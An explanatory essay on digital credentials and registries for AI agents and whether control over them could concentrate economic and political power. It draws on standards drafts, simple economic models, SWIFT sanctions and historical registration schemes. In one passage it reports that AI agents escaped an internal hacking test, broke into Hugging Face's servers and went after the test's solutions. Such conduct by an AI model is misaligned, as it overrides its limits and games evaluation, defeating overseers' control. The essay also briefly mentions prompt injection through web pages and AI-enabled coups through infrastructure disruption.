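# Could credentials and registries for AI agents concentrate power?

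## How an AI agent shows who it is and whom it acts for

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a person or organisation, known as its principal. Agents now compare prices, order goods, fill in forms and pay. A shop or bank receives only their messages over the internet, and its staff can hardly tell from these whether they are dealing with a customer's assistant or a fraudster's script. Companies, standards bodies and governments are therefore building digital credentials, which are signed statements about an agent that others can check, and registries, which are lists of recognised agents or of the people who run them. These tools help against fraud, but they also put somebody in charge of issuing, demanding and revoking the proof, and a person whose agent lacks it may be unable to buy, sell or file forms online.

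Many people now give an agent their own password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that a shop's records then show the customer acting when software acted, and nobody can prove afterwards which it was. The specialists want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

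### Keys, signatures and credentials

An agent signs messages using a pair of long numbers. Its software generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and computes from it a public key, which anyone may have. Working backwards from the public key to the private one would take an impractical amount of computing. To sign a message, the software combines it with the private key to produce a digital signature, which is another long number. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can run a check that succeeds only if the signature was made from exactly that message with the matching private key. If someone changes "2 pumps" to "20 pumps" after the message is signed, the check fails.

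A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed, but not who the holder is, since anyone can make a key pair in a second. A credential can supply that information. It is a statement, signed by an issuer such as a bank or government office, that ties a fact the issuer has established to the agent's public key. The service that receives the credential, called the relying party, verifies the issuer's signature and checks that the credential has not expired or been revoked (cancelled early by the issuer). It also sends the agent a fresh random number to sign, because a thief who copied the credential without the private key could not produce that signature. No calculation can determine whether the issuer is trustworthy, so the relying party must still decide whether to trust it.

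Much software skips the random number and uses an access key or "bearer token", a string of characters that works for whoever presents it. NIST points out that such strings do not prove identity, and that people leave them in configuration files and logs.

Attestation is signed evidence about the state of a device or program. For example, a security chip measures the software that is running and signs the result. A registry lets a relying party look up an agent, an operator or a key instead of investigating each newcomer. Delegation is the principal's grant of limited authority to the agent, ideally narrow, short-lived and easy to cancel. The usual tool for delegation is OAuth, a nearly twenty-year-old standard that lets an application act for you without your giving it your password (Flanagan, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, 2026). An agent can also pass part of its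 task to a second agent. Each step in such a chain must narrow the permitted actions, according to *AI Identity*, a survey of the field by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026).

### Four questions that people run together

"Who is this agent?" can mean at least four things: which software it is, who operates it, whom it acts for, and what it is allowed to do.

Knowing an agent's software, its operator, its principal (whom it acts for) or its permissions does not establish the other three. A million people can run the same program, so its name does not identify the operator. A hosting company can operate agents for thousands of customers, so the operator's name does not identify the principal. The principal's name does not settle what the agent may do, because someone who lets an agent buy spare parts has not let it take out a loan. Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When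 We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software is making a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it, and that a service can establish that an agent has authority without learning who granted it, as with a prepaid voucher.

Otsuka and colleagues divide the question of which software is acting into three parts: the trained model, the agent as someone has configured it (with its instructions and tools), and the "workload", the copy currently running on a particular machine. Their remaining category, delegated identity, covers both the principal and the permissions. They add that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so under any scheme of this kind, even a sound credential doesn't guarantee what the agent will do next. An attacker can also put hostile instructions in a web page the agent reads without invalidating the agent's credentials.

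### An order for two pumps

For example, a self-employed washing machine repairer might run an agent on a laptop, using a freely downloaded AI model, to order two pumps from a large parts shop and pay $180. The repairer is both the agent's operator and its principal.

Suppose the shop accepts agents only with a credential, an attestation and a written delegation. The repairer gets the credential from an identity company, then signs a delegation that lets this agent's key buy parts from this shop, up to $300 an order, until Friday. The parties then check different things:

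- The identity company checks the repairer's papers, and that the repairer controls the agent's private key.
- The shop checks the credential, the agent's fresh signature, the limits in the delegation and the attestation. It also looks for the agent or its issuer in whatever registry it uses.
- The payment company checks that the repairer authorised this amount to this shop, that the money is there, and that the authority still stands.
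- The repairer's agent checks that the website really belongs to the shop, and that the price and the part numbers match the instructions.

The purchase passes six control points, places where someone can admit, refuse or watch the agent.

| Control point | Who might hold it here | What it can mean for the repairer |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing | The identity company | No credential without the right papers, or without the fee |
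| Attesting | The maker of the laptop, its operating system or the approved software | The agent works, but fails the check because the repairer altered its code |
| Listing | Whoever keeps the registry | The agent, or its issuer, is missing from the list |
| Requiring | The shop, the payment company or a legislature | No sale to any agent without the proof |
| Revoking | The identity company, the registry's keeper or the repairer | A credential that worked on Monday fails on Tuesday |
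| Logging | Any of them | The sale goes through and leaves a record of what the repairer buys, and when |

Requiring a credential gives the other five much of their force. If the shop sells to anyone who pays, the repairer loses nothing by being refused a credential. Revoking a credential can harm the repairer, but it can also protect them if someone steals the laptop.

Logging an agent's identifier can expose private information about the person it acts for. Flanagan gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline needs only some of that information, but if several services see the same identifier, someone may be able to combine what each one learned. Flanagan also lists reasons for identifying agents. Services want to settle liability, keep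 out attackers and serve agents more efficiently. Some businesses also have a reason to identify agents because an agent that buys exactly the right thing without ever seeing an advertisement threatens them.

### The 2024 proposal for AI IDs

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) works out an early version of the idea in some detail. It proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one chat session with one user, because two sessions with the same system can behave quite differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID has two parts. The first is an identifier, a unique string made of a code for the system and a code for the instance. The second is a set of attributes, which can include any other useful information. The paper tentatively suggests three: the developer's published description of the system, a database of its past incidents, and links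 to any instances that created this one or that it created. The ID would include a user's identity only where the stakes are high, and perhaps only authorities could see that identity.

An ID is of little use if others can fake it. Chan and colleagues consider an attacker who alters an ID in transit, one who forges an ID in someone else's name, and one who attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. They argue that signatures and related tools could deal with all three attacks. They set aside whether the ID's author deserves trust and whether the attributes in the ID are accurate.

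They foresaw three main uses for agent IDs. The first is shutdown. If an agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums, several forums can report the same ID to the deployer, the company running the agent, which can investigate and switch it off. Without a shared ID, each forum can block the agent, but it moves on to the next. The second is certification. An auditor who reads the agent's history and finds no planted instructions can add a certificate to its ID, but this gives the auditor access to everything in that history. The third is investigation. If a user's agent starts sub-agents at several companies to make scam calls, the police can follow the linked IDs back to the user.

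The authors acknowledge that in this last case IDs might only save time, since the police could trace internet addresses instead. They also note that a scammer could run agents privately and attach no ID at all, unless the telephone company requires one. The central difficulty is that a voluntary scheme misses the people most worth catching, but making IDs compulsory to reach them would place the same requirement on the repairer with a laptop.

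Chan and colleagues saw that problem. Their design assumes that a company, the deployer, runs the agent and attaches the ID. They warn that if services start to require IDs, people who run their own agents will need an easy way to get one, or they "could be locked out of services or be forced to use a deployer". They suggest Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates automatically, as a model for a remedy, and leave the details to later work. They also warn that if IDs carry information about users, services could rank those users and unfairly deny some of them access because of a misleading correlation with fraud. Governments could force deployers to reveal who is behind an ID. If agents with IDs come to deal mainly with each other, everyone else may have no real choice about adopting IDs.

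They advise services to ask for IDs where an agent can do serious damage, such as by making large payments or contacting strangers, and to slow down agents without IDs but still let them in. The repairer's agent could then buy the two pumps, since that isn't a large payment. But this is only advice, and a shop that finds it cheaper to refuse agents without IDs has no reason to follow it.

### Why demand has grown

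On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events but still did not know which model was behind it. Five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own models, which had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and gone after the test's solutions. A victim in that position needs a way to find the operator, and in August the US official Doug Cossa noted that the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). But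 an ID rule alone would not have stopped the break-in, because the agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws, and an agent that gets in that way need not show its own ID. The episode also shows a risk of favouring hosted AI too heavily. Safety filters on the commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigators from analysing the attack, so they used an open model on their own machines.

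### Where the standards stand in late 2026

Much of the technology exists, but the parts specific to agents are mostly drafts. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the field in April 2026 and found that methods for proving which workload is running were the most mature part, and that OAuth was adequate for a single step of delegation. They found no standard that covered an agent's whole lifecycle, and none in use for verifying long chains of delegation.

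Some people think the main task is to combine existing standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026), a draft from February, proposes applying those standards to agents and defines no new protocols. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account from the same team, summarises the problem as "We have an assembly gap." Their personal draft has since moved into a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Others want new protocols or extensions to OAuth, and *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) found two unrelated proposals that are both called AAuth. A separate IETF group is developing Web Bot Auth, a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) places it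 among the efforts of at least nine organisations. Work on logging is further behind, and the agenda for the IETF's November session on auditing agents was still about what a future group should cover.

In February 2026, the US NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards can be applied to agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out design principles in October. Neither is a binding standard.

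Most of this work suits a company managing its own agents better than it suits the repairer. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the NIST project is not aimed at outside agents from untrusted sources, and the repairer's laptop is an untrusted source to the shop. NIST calls consumer agents the harder case, and describes work by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure logins, on binding an agent's credentials to its user as "still in early phases". *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft with co-authors at Anthropic and OpenAI, describes a possible easier path for everyone else. The platform that hosts an agent signs for the agent's identity, and once a service has chosen to trust the platform, it can accept agents it has never seen before. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF and does not cover access on behalf of a user. The arrangement would be very convenient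 for a large host, but the repairer has no host and would have to persuade the shop to trust a laptop.

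## How control over identification could become economic and political power

If the parts shop turns the repairer's agent away, the repairer can try another shop, or open the website and order the two pumps by hand. That costs perhaps ten minutes. For control over credentials to become power over who takes part in the economy, five things would have to be true together:

1. AI agents carry a large part of commerce.
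2. The major relying parties demand a credential from them.
3. Only a few bodies can grant a credential that those relying parties accept.
4. Those bodies, or someone who can give them orders, have discretion over whom to refuse.
5. Someone without a credential has no cheap way around the demand.

As of December 2026, only the discretion clearly exists.

### How far the premises hold

AI agents still make few purchases. AI services sent 91% more traffic to US retail sites on Cyber Monday than a year earlier, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), but people who click through from a chatbot usually still complete the purchase themselves. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, reports an estimate from Ndidi Oteh, who runs the marketing company Accenture Song, that agents made under 1% of US purchases on Black Friday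 and Cyber Monday and could make 10% next year. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026) gives 0.4% of online transactions. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, gives one order in 6,150, which is about 25 times lower than Huxiu's figure, so the two figures probably measure different things. All these shares are small, but they are growing fast. Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, reports in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that agent orders on its network are at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. If growth stopped now, control over agents' credentials would bring little economic power.

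Most shops also don't demand a credential. The US has no federal law on AI identity, as Otsuka and colleagues note, and retailers disagree about whether to allow outside agents. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new personal agent, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Shopify welcomed it (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*). eBay's user agreement prohibits "buy-for-me agents" that place orders without human review, and *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) describes users whose Muse could no longer read eBay's listings. It isn't clear that a credential would have helped in these cases. Amazon knew whose agent Muse was, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that it plans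 to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. An issuer's refusal does no harm at shops that ask for no credential, and shops that refuse all outside agents hold the power themselves.

Credentials for AI agents still come from scattered sources. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that no widely trusted issuer exists and that no single operator has the standing to build one. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of listing agents, from a central registry to files that developers publish about their own agents. As long as shops accept credentials from many issuers, a person refused by one can go to another.

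Some people would like to replace this with a single authoritative list. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry of companies through which AI agents would do business. Today a bank that considers lending to a company looks it up in the state's company register, then contacts its managers to confirm that the person applying may act for it. The proposed registry, which the paper calls the "trusted root", would also hold the company's public keys, so the bank's software could verify an agent's signature in milliseconds. This would be an improvement for the bank, but a company removed from the registry would fail the check at every bank on the same day.

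Discretion matters less if an issuer must accept everyone who meets published conditions and rejected applicants can appeal. *Law at the Speed of AI* partly addresses this by proposing registries whose operators owe duties to a court or regulator. Such duties would restrain a company that wants to hurt a competitor, but they would be much less effective against a government that can rewrite the conditions or replace the regulator.

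Agents can currently get around identification systems easily by using shops' ordinary web pages, where they fill the cart and type in the address as a person would. In the week of 23 November, 80% of the agent orders that Forter counted went through these pages, up from 15% in early September. The other 20% used a commerce protocol, in which the shop gives the agent a checkout built for agents. The increase came with Muse, which uses ordinary pages and now places over half of the agent orders on Forter's network. Even blocking an agent may not fully work. When eBay blocked Muse, Muse sometimes sent users to other sites that mirrored eBay's listings. Shops could keep agents off their ordinary pages by requiring every visitor to prove that they are human, but then the issuers of that proof would decide who gets in.

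### What exclusion would cost

A small model shows how the premises combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Loss from exclusion = V × s × (1 − r)

Here V is the income that someone earns through agents, s is the share of counterparties that require the credential, and r is the fraction of the affected income that the person can recover in other ways. The model assumes that each counterparty brings in about the same income. If V = 1,000 and s = 0.7, the loss is 560 when the person recovers a fifth of the affected income (r = 0.2) and 70 when they recover nine tenths (r = 0.9).

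The loss is also roughly the most a person would give up, in fees or obedience, to avoid exclusion. An issuer's threat is therefore eight times stronger in one case than in the other, even though the credential and the shops are the same. An official could limit an issuer's power without regulating the issuer by protecting the other routes, for example by requiring shops to keep a checkout that people can use by hand.

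V is tiny today. A business with an income of 1,000 that earns 0.4% of it through agents has a V of 4, so even total exclusion costs it no more than 4. For the repairer, r is also close to 1, because ordering by hand works. But r could fall even if every website stays open. If rival repairers' agents compare hundreds of suppliers overnight, a repairer who does the same work by hand will lose jobs to cheaper rivals. The values of s and r are also linked, because one of the "other routes" is to deal with shops that don't require the credential, and few of those remain when s rises to 0.95. If r then falls to 0.05, the loss is about 900.

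### How a voluntary credential becomes compulsory

A shop doesn't need a law to start refusing agents without credentials. Suppose that a share c of honest agents have one. Let m be the shop's margin on all orders from honest agents, and f the abuse it would avoid by refusing agents without credentials. The refusal costs the shop the margin on honest agents that lack one, which is (1 − c)m. It pays once

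f > (1 − c)m

If m = 50 and f = 10 (again, invented figures), the shop changes its policy when c rises above 0.8. At c = 0.5, it would give up 25 to save 10, so it lets everyone in. At c = 0.9, it would give up only 5 to save 10, so it stops doing so.

Shops also affect one another. A phone shop with more fraud, say f = 20, starts to require the credential when c passes 0.6. Its customers then get credentials for their agents, which might raise c to 0.82 and lead the parts shop to require the credential too. That might raise c to 0.92, which is enough for a bookshop with an f of only 5 to do the same. Each shop has only compared two costs, without consulting the others. The people still excluded are those who found it hardest to get a credential, and they are too few for the loss of their business to matter much to any shop.

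c still looks well below the threshold. If we use protocol checkout as a rough stand-in for a credential, c is about 0.2 on Forter's network, and a shop that required credentials would lose 40 to save 10. Forter warns shops that blanket challenges to automated browsers turn paying customers away. The threshold rises if fraudsters can get credentials, because f then shrinks. It also rises if shops follow Chan and colleagues' advice to slow down agents without IDs rather than refuse them. If slowing them down prevents most of the abuse, refusing them outright might save the shop only another 2, and would be worthwhile only above c = 0.96.

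The model leaves out one motive that could make shops act much sooner. Bishop describes Amazon's block as part of a larger fight over who controls the shopping experience and the relationship with the customer. A shop that wants to keep that control gains even from refusing honest agents. If keeping customers on its own pages is worth another 15, the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.5, and the shop can still describe the rule as a security measure.

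### SWIFT and "weaponized interdependence"

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe how governments take advantage of networks that businesses built for convenience. A newcomer to such a network gains most by connecting to whoever already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up with most of the traffic. Leaving a hub is hard unless many others leave at the same time. A government with legal authority over the hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

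Their main example is SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. In the 1970s a group of European and American banks feared depending on a messaging system owned by one competitor, the First National City Bank of New York, so they built their own near Brussels. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and nearly all banks depended on it. After SWIFT refused to admit the French post office, the European Commission found in 1997 that it held a monopoly and had to give open access. More institutions then joined, which increased the dependence on SWIFT.

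An international anti-money-laundering body asked for SWIFT's records in 1992, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed them. This demand was harder for SWIFT to refuse because it kept a copy in Virginia, and it secretly supplied data for years.

In 2012, an American advocacy group accused SWIFT of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme, and a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions against SWIFT. The European Union then banned financial messaging services for listed Iranian institutions, and SWIFT disconnected them that year. Iran's major banks, including its central bank, lost access to the international payment system, and regaining access became a leading Iranian demand in the nuclear talks. In 2018, the United States left the resulting agreement and threatened SWIFT again. The EU objected, but SWIFT still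 removed key Iranian institutions.

SWIFT's managers had not wanted to disconnect banks, which its former chief executive called "an extraordinary and unprecedented step". A credential issuer with good intentions and a fair admissions policy could also be ordered to cut off agents against its wishes, so the premise about discretion has to include anyone who can give the issuer orders.

Payment instructions travel through SWIFT, but a shop can verify an AI agent's signed credential without contacting the issuer, who then learns nothing about the purchase. This protection disappears if the shop asks the issuer each time whether the credential is still valid. Even without those checks, the issuer could cut off an agent by refusing to renew its credential.

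Farrell and Newman argue that a government can use a hub for power only if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. The United States could collect a great deal of information from internet companies on its territory, but it lacked the institutions to make them cut other countries off. Trade in a commodity with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure doesn't produce hubs. The nearest equivalent for agents would be many interchangeable credential issuers under different governments.

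### Rulers who need fewer people

Writing on AI-enabled seizures of power adds an argument that doesn't apply to banks. Taking or keeping power unlawfully has always required helpers, such as soldiers, police officers and clerks, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do much of their work, a small group needs far fewer helpers.

Credentials could further reduce the number of people whose cooperation a government needs. Today, a government that wants to shut an opposition party out of economic life has to involve banks, landlords, printers and payment companies, whose staff can delay, leak the order or challenge it in court. If the party's agents did its bookkeeping, collected its donations and booked its halls, and everyone they dealt with used software that checked the same revocation list, one new entry could stop all of this within minutes without any clerk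 having to agree. If the list covered thousands of people, their agents would all stop at once, when those people would need them to organise a protest or find a lawyer.

This projection depends on all five premises and on a government willing to act. A party could also go back to telephones and paper, though its opponents would still have their agents. Credentials might even help restrain a ruler if they tie each government AI agent to a named official whom a court can later hold responsible.

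*Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a danger that doesn't depend on credentials, which were also irrelevant in the break-in at Hugging Face. It argues that a small group with a model like Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, wouldn't need overwhelming force if it could disrupt important digital infrastructure at the right moment.

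### Whether models, computing power and payments matter more

That post points to a good objection to the whole argument. An agent with a perfect credential still needs a model, a computer to run on and a way to pay, and whoever controls any of these can exclude people too. Card networks can stop a business from being paid without consulting any registry of agents, and SWIFT's power was itself over payments.

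The strength of this objection depends on what becomes scarce. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups* expects comparable abilities to reach other companies and eventually open models, which anyone can download. In that case a government couldn't take these abilities away from its opponents by withdrawing a model, but it could still get shops and banks to ignore its opponents' agents. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reach a similar conclusion from economics in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that as AI makes work cheap, people's capacity to check it becomes the scarce resource, so profits move to reliable data, cryptographic proof of where things came from, and firms that accept liability when something goes wrong.

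The paper is a theoretical model, and it doesn't show that issuers of credentials would be the ones to profit. Signing a statement costs almost nothing, so an issuer can charge a high price only if shops trust very few issuers. Insurers that cover losses from an agent's actions may have a stronger position.

The objection is harder to answer for payments. Nearly every purchase requires a payment, so payment companies have power over buyers even without agent credentials. Control over identification would add the most power where no payment is involved, as when an agent files a form, applies for a job or reads a website. It would also add considerable power if the payment company itself issued the credentials.

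### Whether identification helps newcomers

Another objection is that without agent credentials, shops would still decide which agents to admit, and the easiest way would be to recognise a few famous brands. The market is already concentrated, with Muse, Grok and ChatGPT placing 90% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the last full week of November. A small developer can't negotiate with ten thousand shops, but its agent can sign every request with the same key, which lets any shop build a record of the key holder's behaviour. In that case, identification would spread power, because an unknown agent could earn trust without belonging to a large company.

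Cloudflare, whose network filters visitors for many websites, argues in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that if anyone can implement the standards, site owners can choose their own identity providers and partners. It has also published a registry format that lets anyone keep a list of agents, and a website can load several lists at once.

That is a serious answer to the worry about having few issuers, provided that websites use several lists. Most small shops have no time to compare lists and will probably accept whatever their provider turns on. Cloudflare keeps its own list, and its *The age of agents* explains that developers must apply to join and comply with the company's policy. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that applicants must also reach a certain volume of traffic, and that agents drop off the list when their traffic goes quiet. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's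 Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* raises a related concern that a competitor of one of Cloudflare's partners might end up on the company's block list, to the partner's benefit. An honest agent that orders pumps twice a month would struggle to meet any volume threshold. The repairer gains from being identifiable only if the shop will judge the agent's key itself or accept a list that admits very small users.

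## Earlier registration schemes: printers, companies, residents and welfare recipients

English printers, company founders, Chinese villagers and Indian families on food rations have all depended on lists kept by someone else. Their histories are relevant to the questions the repairer would have about a list of AI agents: who can get on it, who decides, what people off the list lose, and what stops its keeper from abusing it.

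Much depends on whether the registry's keeper may turn applicants away for reasons of its own, as in discretionary registration, or must accept everyone who meets published conditions, as in rule-based registration.

### The Stationers' Company, 1557 to 1695

In 1557 Queen Mary granted a royal charter to the Stationers' Company, a London guild of booksellers, bookbinders and printers. Only its members and people with a licence from the Crown could then print for sale in England. The guild had 97 full members, according to UWM Libraries' *Expiration of the Licensing Act*. Deazley (2008) points out in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* that the privilege was unusually strong, because a member of one London guild could normally take up the trade of another.

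The Company then wrote its own rules. Before printing a book, a member had to get permission from the Company's wardens and enter the book in the Company's register. The entry gave that member the sole right to print it. In December 1557 the Company fined Robert Caley four shillings for failing to get permission first. Authors weren't members, so they couldn't hold the rights to their own books. Members had to take trade disputes to the Company's court before any other, and the Company could search premises for work by outsiders. The same group of traders therefore controlled admission, the register, enforcement and appeals.

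Historians disagree about whether the Company was also the Crown's censor. The charter's preamble complains of "seditious and heretical books", and older accounts describe a bargain in which the stationers policed the press in return for their monopoly. Deazley doubts this. The guild had already asked for a charter in 1542, so the idea was probably its own. Of some 1,600 register entries between 1557 and 1571, only about fifty record approval by an outside authority, nearly always a bishop or archbishop. Elizabeth I, a Protestant, confirmed the charter in 1559 with its praise of Catholic doctrine intact, which suggests that nobody took the preamble very seriously. She mostly relied on proclamations and treason laws to suppress books. The register was mainly a business tool in these years, but a later government put it to other uses.

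That happened after the civil war, when the Licensing Act of 1662 made it illegal to print almost anything without both an entry in the Company's register and an official's approval. The Act, published on British History Online as *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*, divided approval by subject. Senior judges approved law books, the secretaries of state approved history and politics, and the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London approved most of the rest. A carpenter who built a press, a smith who forged its ironwork and a landlord who let a room for it all had to tell the Company first or forfeit £5. The nearest equivalent today would be a duty on computer makers to report every customer who might run an agent. The number of master printers was to fall to twenty as the existing ones died, and the Archbishop and the Bishop would fill vacancies after that.

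Even so, the Crown's officials didn't trust the Company. According to Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008), the Act let royal messengers search for illegal printing alongside the stationers, and Roger L'Estrange, the official in charge of the press, thought the stationers themselves undermined the controls. His suspicion made sense, since a bookseller lost money when somebody pirated his titles but could make money on a banned pamphlet.

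Parliament had passed the Act for only two years and had to keep renewing it. It lapsed from 1679 to 1685, and ended for good in 1695 when the House of Commons refused another renewal. The Commons argued that the courts could punish seditious writers without the Act, and that it imposed heavy penalties in matters that concerned neither Church nor state. It also objected to compulsory entry in the register, which let the Company obstruct harmless books and claim other people's work. The philosopher John Locke, who had been advising one of the MPs involved, complained about the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers" and its expensive, badly printed editions of Latin authors. Deazley concludes that such abuses of the trade did more to end the Act than love of free speech did.

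The House of Lords wanted to keep the Act and tried to put it back into the renewal bill. If the Act had been permanent, the Lords could have saved it by blocking repeal, but because it had an expiry date, the Commons could end it by refusing to renew it. After it lapsed, printers were soon working in Birmingham, Chester and Salisbury, according to UWM Libraries.

The Company's register survived in a weaker form. The Statute of Anne of 1710 gave authors rights in their books for a limited term, and owners still had to enter a book in the register to enforce the penalties against pirates. But the Company's clerk could no longer block this protection by refusing to make the entry. The owner could announce the refusal in the government's official newspaper and get the same protection, and the clerk had to pay the owner £20.

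### Company charters and open incorporation

An incorporated company can own property, sue and outlive its founders. In England before 1844, founders generally needed a royal charter or a private Act of Parliament to create one. Both were expensive, and existing companies could lobby against a new competitor. The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 created a registrar who had to register any company whose promoters filed the required papers. Parliament added limited liability in 1855, which meant shareholders could lose only what they had agreed to invest. From 1856, seven people could form a company by signing a short document and registering it.

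American states made a similar change. Their legislatures had granted charters one at a time, and in New York the governing party rewarded its friends with bank charters. New York opened incorporation to many manufacturers in 1811 and to banks in 1838. From the 1840s, many states amended their constitutions to restrict or forbid charters for individual companies.

Unregistered businesses could still trade as partnerships, though each partner was liable for all the debts and a death could dissolve the firm. English lawyers also used trusts to imitate some features of a company. A refusal therefore did little harm to a small workshop, but it could stop a planned railway, which needed money from hundreds of strangers.

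The economists Douglass North and John Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast give this kind of change a large role in economic history. In *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History*, they argue that most societies keep the peace by restricting who may form organisations. The restriction creates "rents", profits that exist only because others can't compete for them. Powerful groups share these profits and would lose them in a fight, so they have a reason not to fight. When a ruler grants a company charter as a favour, for example, the ruler gets loyalty or money, the holder gets a protected market, and both have an interest in keeping others out.

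A few developed societies instead opened economic and political organisation to nearly everyone. Once anybody can register a company, politicians can no longer sell the right to do so, and people who lose from a policy can set up a business, newspaper or party to oppose it. In this account, economic and political competition protect each other. An issuer with discretion over agents' credentials would therefore be a problem even if it never refused anybody, because every applicant would still have a reason to please it.

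The theory covers all of recorded history and can't isolate the effect of company law from the effects of wider voting rights or better courts. England had also been industrialising for decades before 1844, so open incorporation didn't start its growth, though it may have helped that growth spread. The history is better evidence that rulers valued their discretion over charters than that ending this discretion made countries rich.

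Rules can exclude people too. New York's banking law of 1838 allowed anyone to start a bank if they had $100,000 in capital. Undemanding rules can admit people who should be kept out. For many years Britain's company register accepted almost any correctly completed form, which made it useful to money launderers. In 2018 a businessman became the first person convicted of filing false information with the register. He had formed a company in the name of a former business secretary and said he wanted to show how easy it was. Britain began to phase in compulsory identity checks for company directors in November 2025.

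### Household registration in China

Chinese citizens typically inherit their *hukou*, or household registration, from their parents. It ties them to a place, and the police have run the system from the start. Nye and Sun trace it in *Beijing’s Hukou Reform Is Not Welfare-Oriented* from rules for the cities in 1951 to a national law in 1958. The law divided the population into agricultural and non-agricultural households and required official permission to move from the countryside to a city. Moves between cities were also restricted. Friedman (2026) writes in *For Those Who Meet the Conditions* that people who left their registered place gave up their claim to health care, schooling, pensions and, in those years, food.

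The link between registration and food proved deadly in the famine of 1959 to 1961. Registered city dwellers received state grain rations and largely survived. Villagers had no comparable ration, and after the state took their grain, the rules stopped them from leaving to look for food. Tens of millions died, most of them in the countryside. Nye and Sun write that the restrictions didn't cause the famine but "determined who died in it". In the loss formula from the previous section, s was close to 1 because nearly every source of food required the registration, and r was close to 0 because there was almost no way to make up the loss.

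China's constitution of 1954 guaranteed freedom of residence. The government dealt with the contradiction by removing the guarantee in a later constitution.

Friedman describes the hukou as based on the Soviet *propiska*, a residence permit that the police recorded in a person's internal passport. The Soviet Union introduced this system in 1932 and didn't give most collective farmers passports until the 1970s, which made it hard for them to leave. Under a Russian law of 1993, residents no longer needed permission to live somewhere and only had to tell the authorities where they lived. Moscow went on refusing to register some newcomers for years, despite rulings against such restrictions by Russia's Constitutional Court.

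China loosened its controls once coastal factories needed workers. From 1985 migrants could live in cities on temporary permits, and the police could detain and send home anyone without one. In 2003 Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old graduate working in Guangzhou, was detained because he couldn't produce a permit, and he died of a beating in custody. The outcry led the government to abolish this form of detention within the year. Friedman connects the outcry to the discovery that Sun had a university degree and wasn't "merely" a migrant worker, so the case is a poor model for protecting people the public doesn't identify with.

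Getting a local registration has since become much easier in most places. Nye and Sun cite an index of how hard it is to settle in 332 cities, which fell from 98.8% in 1999 to 12.6% in 2024. Only nine cities still scored above 50%, but they took in more than a third of the people who moved between provinces in 2020. The biggest cities now often use points, which applicants earn mainly by owning property. A points system is closer to rule-based registration than to an official's private judgement, but its rules favour people who are already well off.

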